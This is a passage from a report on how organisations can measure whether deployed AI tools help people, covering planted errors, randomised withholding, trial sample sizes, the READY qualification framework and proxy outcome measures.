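Doctors might do better at work, where a real patient is waiting for the answer. They might also do worse, because four errors in 18 drafts is a high rate, and experience at airports suggests that when errors are rarer, people miss a larger share of them.

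Planting errors in the AI's advice saves a lot of reviewing. Estimating an over-reliance rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 pieces of wrong advice. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, reviewers would have to check about 810 ordinary cases to find that many.

But someone has to write realistic planted errors and keep them up to date, and staff have to spend time on them. People may be more careful if they suspect a test. Planted errors also make the AI seem less reliable than it is, so staff may start to reject good advice. The organisation should therefore also measure under-reliance.

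The main ethical limit is that a planted error must not reach anyone it could hurt. A clinic could plant a faulty draft if the software blocked the physician from sending it and revealed the error at once. A fake sepsis alert is harder to make safe because it takes a nurse away from real patients, and hiding a genuine alert would be worse. A court should not show a judge a false score for a real defendant, because the score might still influence the judge after it was corrected. The court could use invented cases in training instead. Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are. If an employer punishes people for missing them, staff will have reason to look for signs of a fake instead of checking the work.

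### Which comparisons need the fewest assumptions

Planted errors can show that people follow bad advice, but not whether they would do better without the AI. Finding that out requires a comparison, and some comparisons require much stronger assumptions than others. The table starts with the design that requires the weakest assumptions.

| Comparison | What it must assume | Example |
|---|---|---|
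| Randomly withholding the AI | People without it don't pick up its lessons from those who have it, and outcomes are equally complete in both groups | Kenya, Dane County, Alibaba |
| Staggered rollout | Early and late starters would otherwise have changed in the same way | Support agents at the software company |
| Shadow mode alone | People would respond to the advice as expected | Sepsis model at Mass General Brigham |
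| Before-and-after | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed, or the analysis fully corrects for it | Sepsis alerts in San Diego, deterioration alerts in New Jersey |
| No comparison | Someone already knows what would have happened without the AI | Counts of worrying Claude conversations |

Shadow mode is the best of these methods for measuring the model's accuracy alone. For judging how well people and the model work together, it is most useful alongside random withholding, as at Penda.

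Randomly withholding the AI measures what it contributes, but doesn't correct its measured accuracy for performativity. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, so that doctors can book them follow-up appointments. Randomising the appointments would show whether the predictions are still accurate, whereas randomly hiding the model would show whether patients benefit from it. A hospital might do either with follow-up appointments, but it could hardly randomise antibiotics for patients who may have sepsis.

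Some of the most impressive results came from studies with weaker designs. Before-and-after studies in San Diego and New Jersey linked alerts to fewer deaths, while randomised comparisons found no clear change in treatment failures in Kenya, new arrests in Dane County or repeat contacts at Alibaba. The tools and outcomes differ too much to attribute this contrast to study design alone, and a small randomised trial of Epic's sepsis alert did find a benefit. Still, a hospital's before-and-after figure would probably shrink under a stricter test.

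### When withholding the AI is impractical or unfair

Withholding a tool at random is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, or when some people have to wait anyway, as the support agents did for training. It is hardest to justify when the tool gives urgent warnings that staff already depend on. People may also refuse to work without the AI, as many of METR's developers did.

Even a willing organisation can find it hard to keep the groups separate. Agweyu and colleagues report that a configuration error temporarily gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult during the Kenyan trial. They had decided against having each clinician alternate between working with and without the tool, because clinicians would carry what they learned with it into their work without it. The fall in red first responses suggests that this concern was justified.

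A smaller control group reduces the number of people who go without the AI. Suppose a trial needs 63,000 patients in two equal groups, so 31,500 go without it. With only 10% of patients in the control group, the trial would need about 175,000 patients for the same precision and take nearly three times as long, but 17,500 would go without the AI.

If even a small control group is unacceptable, an organisation can still randomly assign different versions of the tool or compare cases just above and just below an alert threshold.

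### Results that arrive after the tool has changed

Even a well-designed trial can take too long. Detecting a 15% fall in treatment failures at Penda would take about 63,000 patients before allowing for similarities among one clinician's patients. Penda receives about 1,000 visits a day, so if every visit counted, the trial would take 63 days. But in the 2025 study, Penda obtained follow-up data for only about 38.5% of patients. At that rate, the trial would take

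63,000 / (1,000 × 0.385) ≈ 164 days

Korom and colleagues could also include only 46% of visits, because the rest were ineligible or the patient had not consented. Allowing for that brings the total to nearly a year. The 2026 trial lost fewer than 1% of its patients to follow-up, but it employed research assistants to phone patients, which would be expensive at 1,000 patients a day.

Clustering makes the problem worse. Under the formula used for the Kenyan trial, patients seen by *K* clinicians can't provide more information than *K*/ρ unrelated patients, no matter how many each clinician sees. Here ρ is the similarity of outcomes among one clinician's patients. The trial had 103 clinicians and its planning implied a ρ of 0.0056, so the limit is about 18,400 unrelated patients. This is far below 63,000, so other clinics would have to join.

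The tool changes while researchers study its outcomes and publish the results. Penda rewrote prompts and rebuilt the software during the first month of its 2025 rollout. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o as the model they tested, but their trial began on 22 April, so either the model changed in the first weeks or the label is imprecise. The trial ended in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark".

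The working arrangement can matter as much as the software. In the 2025 study, when Penda was coaching its clinicians, the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. In the trial that followed, which offered no extra incentives to use the tool, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have measured time differently, but Penda can't assume that the added time will stay the same when the arrangement changes.

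### Fixed cases and pooled versions

Penda could get a faster answer from a fixed comparison set of several hundred past visits for which physicians have agreed on the right decision. It could run each new prompt or model on them before release. Because every version would be tested on the same cases, a change in patients could not explain a difference in results. If clinicians worked through some of the cases with the new advice, Penda could also measure over-reliance. But the cases will gradually become less typical, clinicians may remember them, and developers may adjust the prompt until it suits those visits. Penda would need to keep some cases hidden from developers and replace others regularly.

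Software can also detect a change in patients before their outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Every day, the software compared the model's outputs over the previous 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients, without using data on who had died.

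The method detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after those changes. Updating the model when the software detected a shift improved its accuracy during the Covid-19 pandemic. This kind of check gives early warning that a model may need attention, but it can't replace outcome data, because staff could start trusting wrong predictions more even if the model's outputs stayed the same.

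Another way to save time is to pool results across versions. Penda could keep a control group throughout, compare each version with the control patients from the same weeks, and average the effects. This works if the versions have similar effects. Suppose the first version cuts treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.4%, its replacement has no effect, and each runs for half the trial. The pooled result is a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, the 15% improvement that Penda hoped for, although the version now in use does nothing. The trial would need about four times as many patients to detect a difference between two versions as to detect an average effect of the same size. Pooling can therefore support a claim about a series of similar tools, but it is weak evidence for the latest one.

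### Qualifying each configuration afresh

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose testing each new configuration before an organisation relies on it. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), comes mainly from researchers at the AI data company Scale AI. It tests an AI agent together with a rule for when a person must review its work.

The organisation sets a target, such as 76% of cases handled correctly, and runs the agent on cases with known answers. It uses some of these cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets the target. It then freezes the rule and tests it on the remaining cases. The configuration qualifies only if the lower end of the margin of error around its test result reaches the target. If it fails, the organisation can't adjust the rule and retest it on the same cases.

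Chatrath and colleagues demonstrated this with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan. The agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and the rule sent low-confidence answers to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, even though it is slightly more accurate on its own. This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

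The framework requires only the retesting that a change makes necessary. An organisation that raises its target can recalculate from saved results. If it changes how it scores answers, it can rescore the old runs if they contain the necessary information. A substantial change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases requires new runs and a new qualification. Penda's rewritten prompts would probably require both, because they change what the model advises.

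The weakest part of the demonstration is the human review, because Chatrath and colleagues didn't carry one out and instead assumed that reviewers would settle 90% of the cases sent to them correctly. Suppose an agent is right in 74 of 100 cases. It handles 60 alone and gets 46 right. People review the other 40, of which the agent had 28 right.

| What reviewers do | Reviewed cases right | All cases right |
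|---|---|---|
| Settle 90% correctly, as assumed | 36 of 40 | 82% |
| Miss two-thirds of the agent's errors | 32 of 40 | 78% |
| Accept every answer | 28 of 40 | 74% |

The middle row uses the rate at which Biro's physicians missed errors, and assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. The resulting 78% is above the target, but not by enough to qualify with 375 test cases, the number Chatrath and colleagues held back. Over-reliance could therefore determine whether the configuration passes.

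The framework can use measured review results instead of an assumption, and it calculates the lowest level of review success at which a configuration would still qualify. An organisation could plant errors to check whether its own reviewers meet that level. It would need to keep repeating the check while the system is in use, because reviewers can become less careful even if the software doesn't change. READY judges answers to tasks, so a medical tool could qualify without anyone knowing whether it improves patients' health.

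### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

Outcomes take so long to appear that most organisations will have to act on process measures and other early counts, and the cases differ on how safe that is.

In Kenya, physicians preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but the trial did not establish that the tool reduced treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues think better processes may eventually benefit patients. They also doubt that a tool used across all of primary care has a good primary outcome, because measures for a single disease capture too little of the tool's value and serious events are too rare.

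The trial does not refute the link between better notes and better health, because the expected benefit was small. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If every treatment failure came from such an error, and all errors were equally risky, this improvement would cut failures from 2.0% to about 1.7%. If an error only doubled the risk of failure, failures would fall to about 1.9%, and detecting that drop would take around 300,000 patients in each group. Penda's result is consistent with a small benefit. It is also consistent with notes improving while care did not, which the experiment in Nigeria suggests can happen.

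The adenoma detection rate, used in cancer screening, has the best record of the proxies, but that record comes from endoscopists working without AI. In Dane County, the score changed commissioners' decisions but had no detectable effect on new arrests. User ratings of chat assistants are an even worse proxy, because conversations with signs of potential harm received more approval than average. Customer support largely avoids the problem, since a company can count repeat contacts within days and has little excuse for relying on chat length alone.

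A practical check is to calculate how much the outcome should change if the process measure drives it. In San Diego, the increase in bundle use could explain less than a third of the reported fall in mortality, so the hospital can't treat bundle use as a measure of lives saved. In Kenya, the expected fall of 0.1 to 0.3 points was too small for the trial to detect, so Penda has no outcome evidence yet to justify either trusting or abandoning its note ratings.
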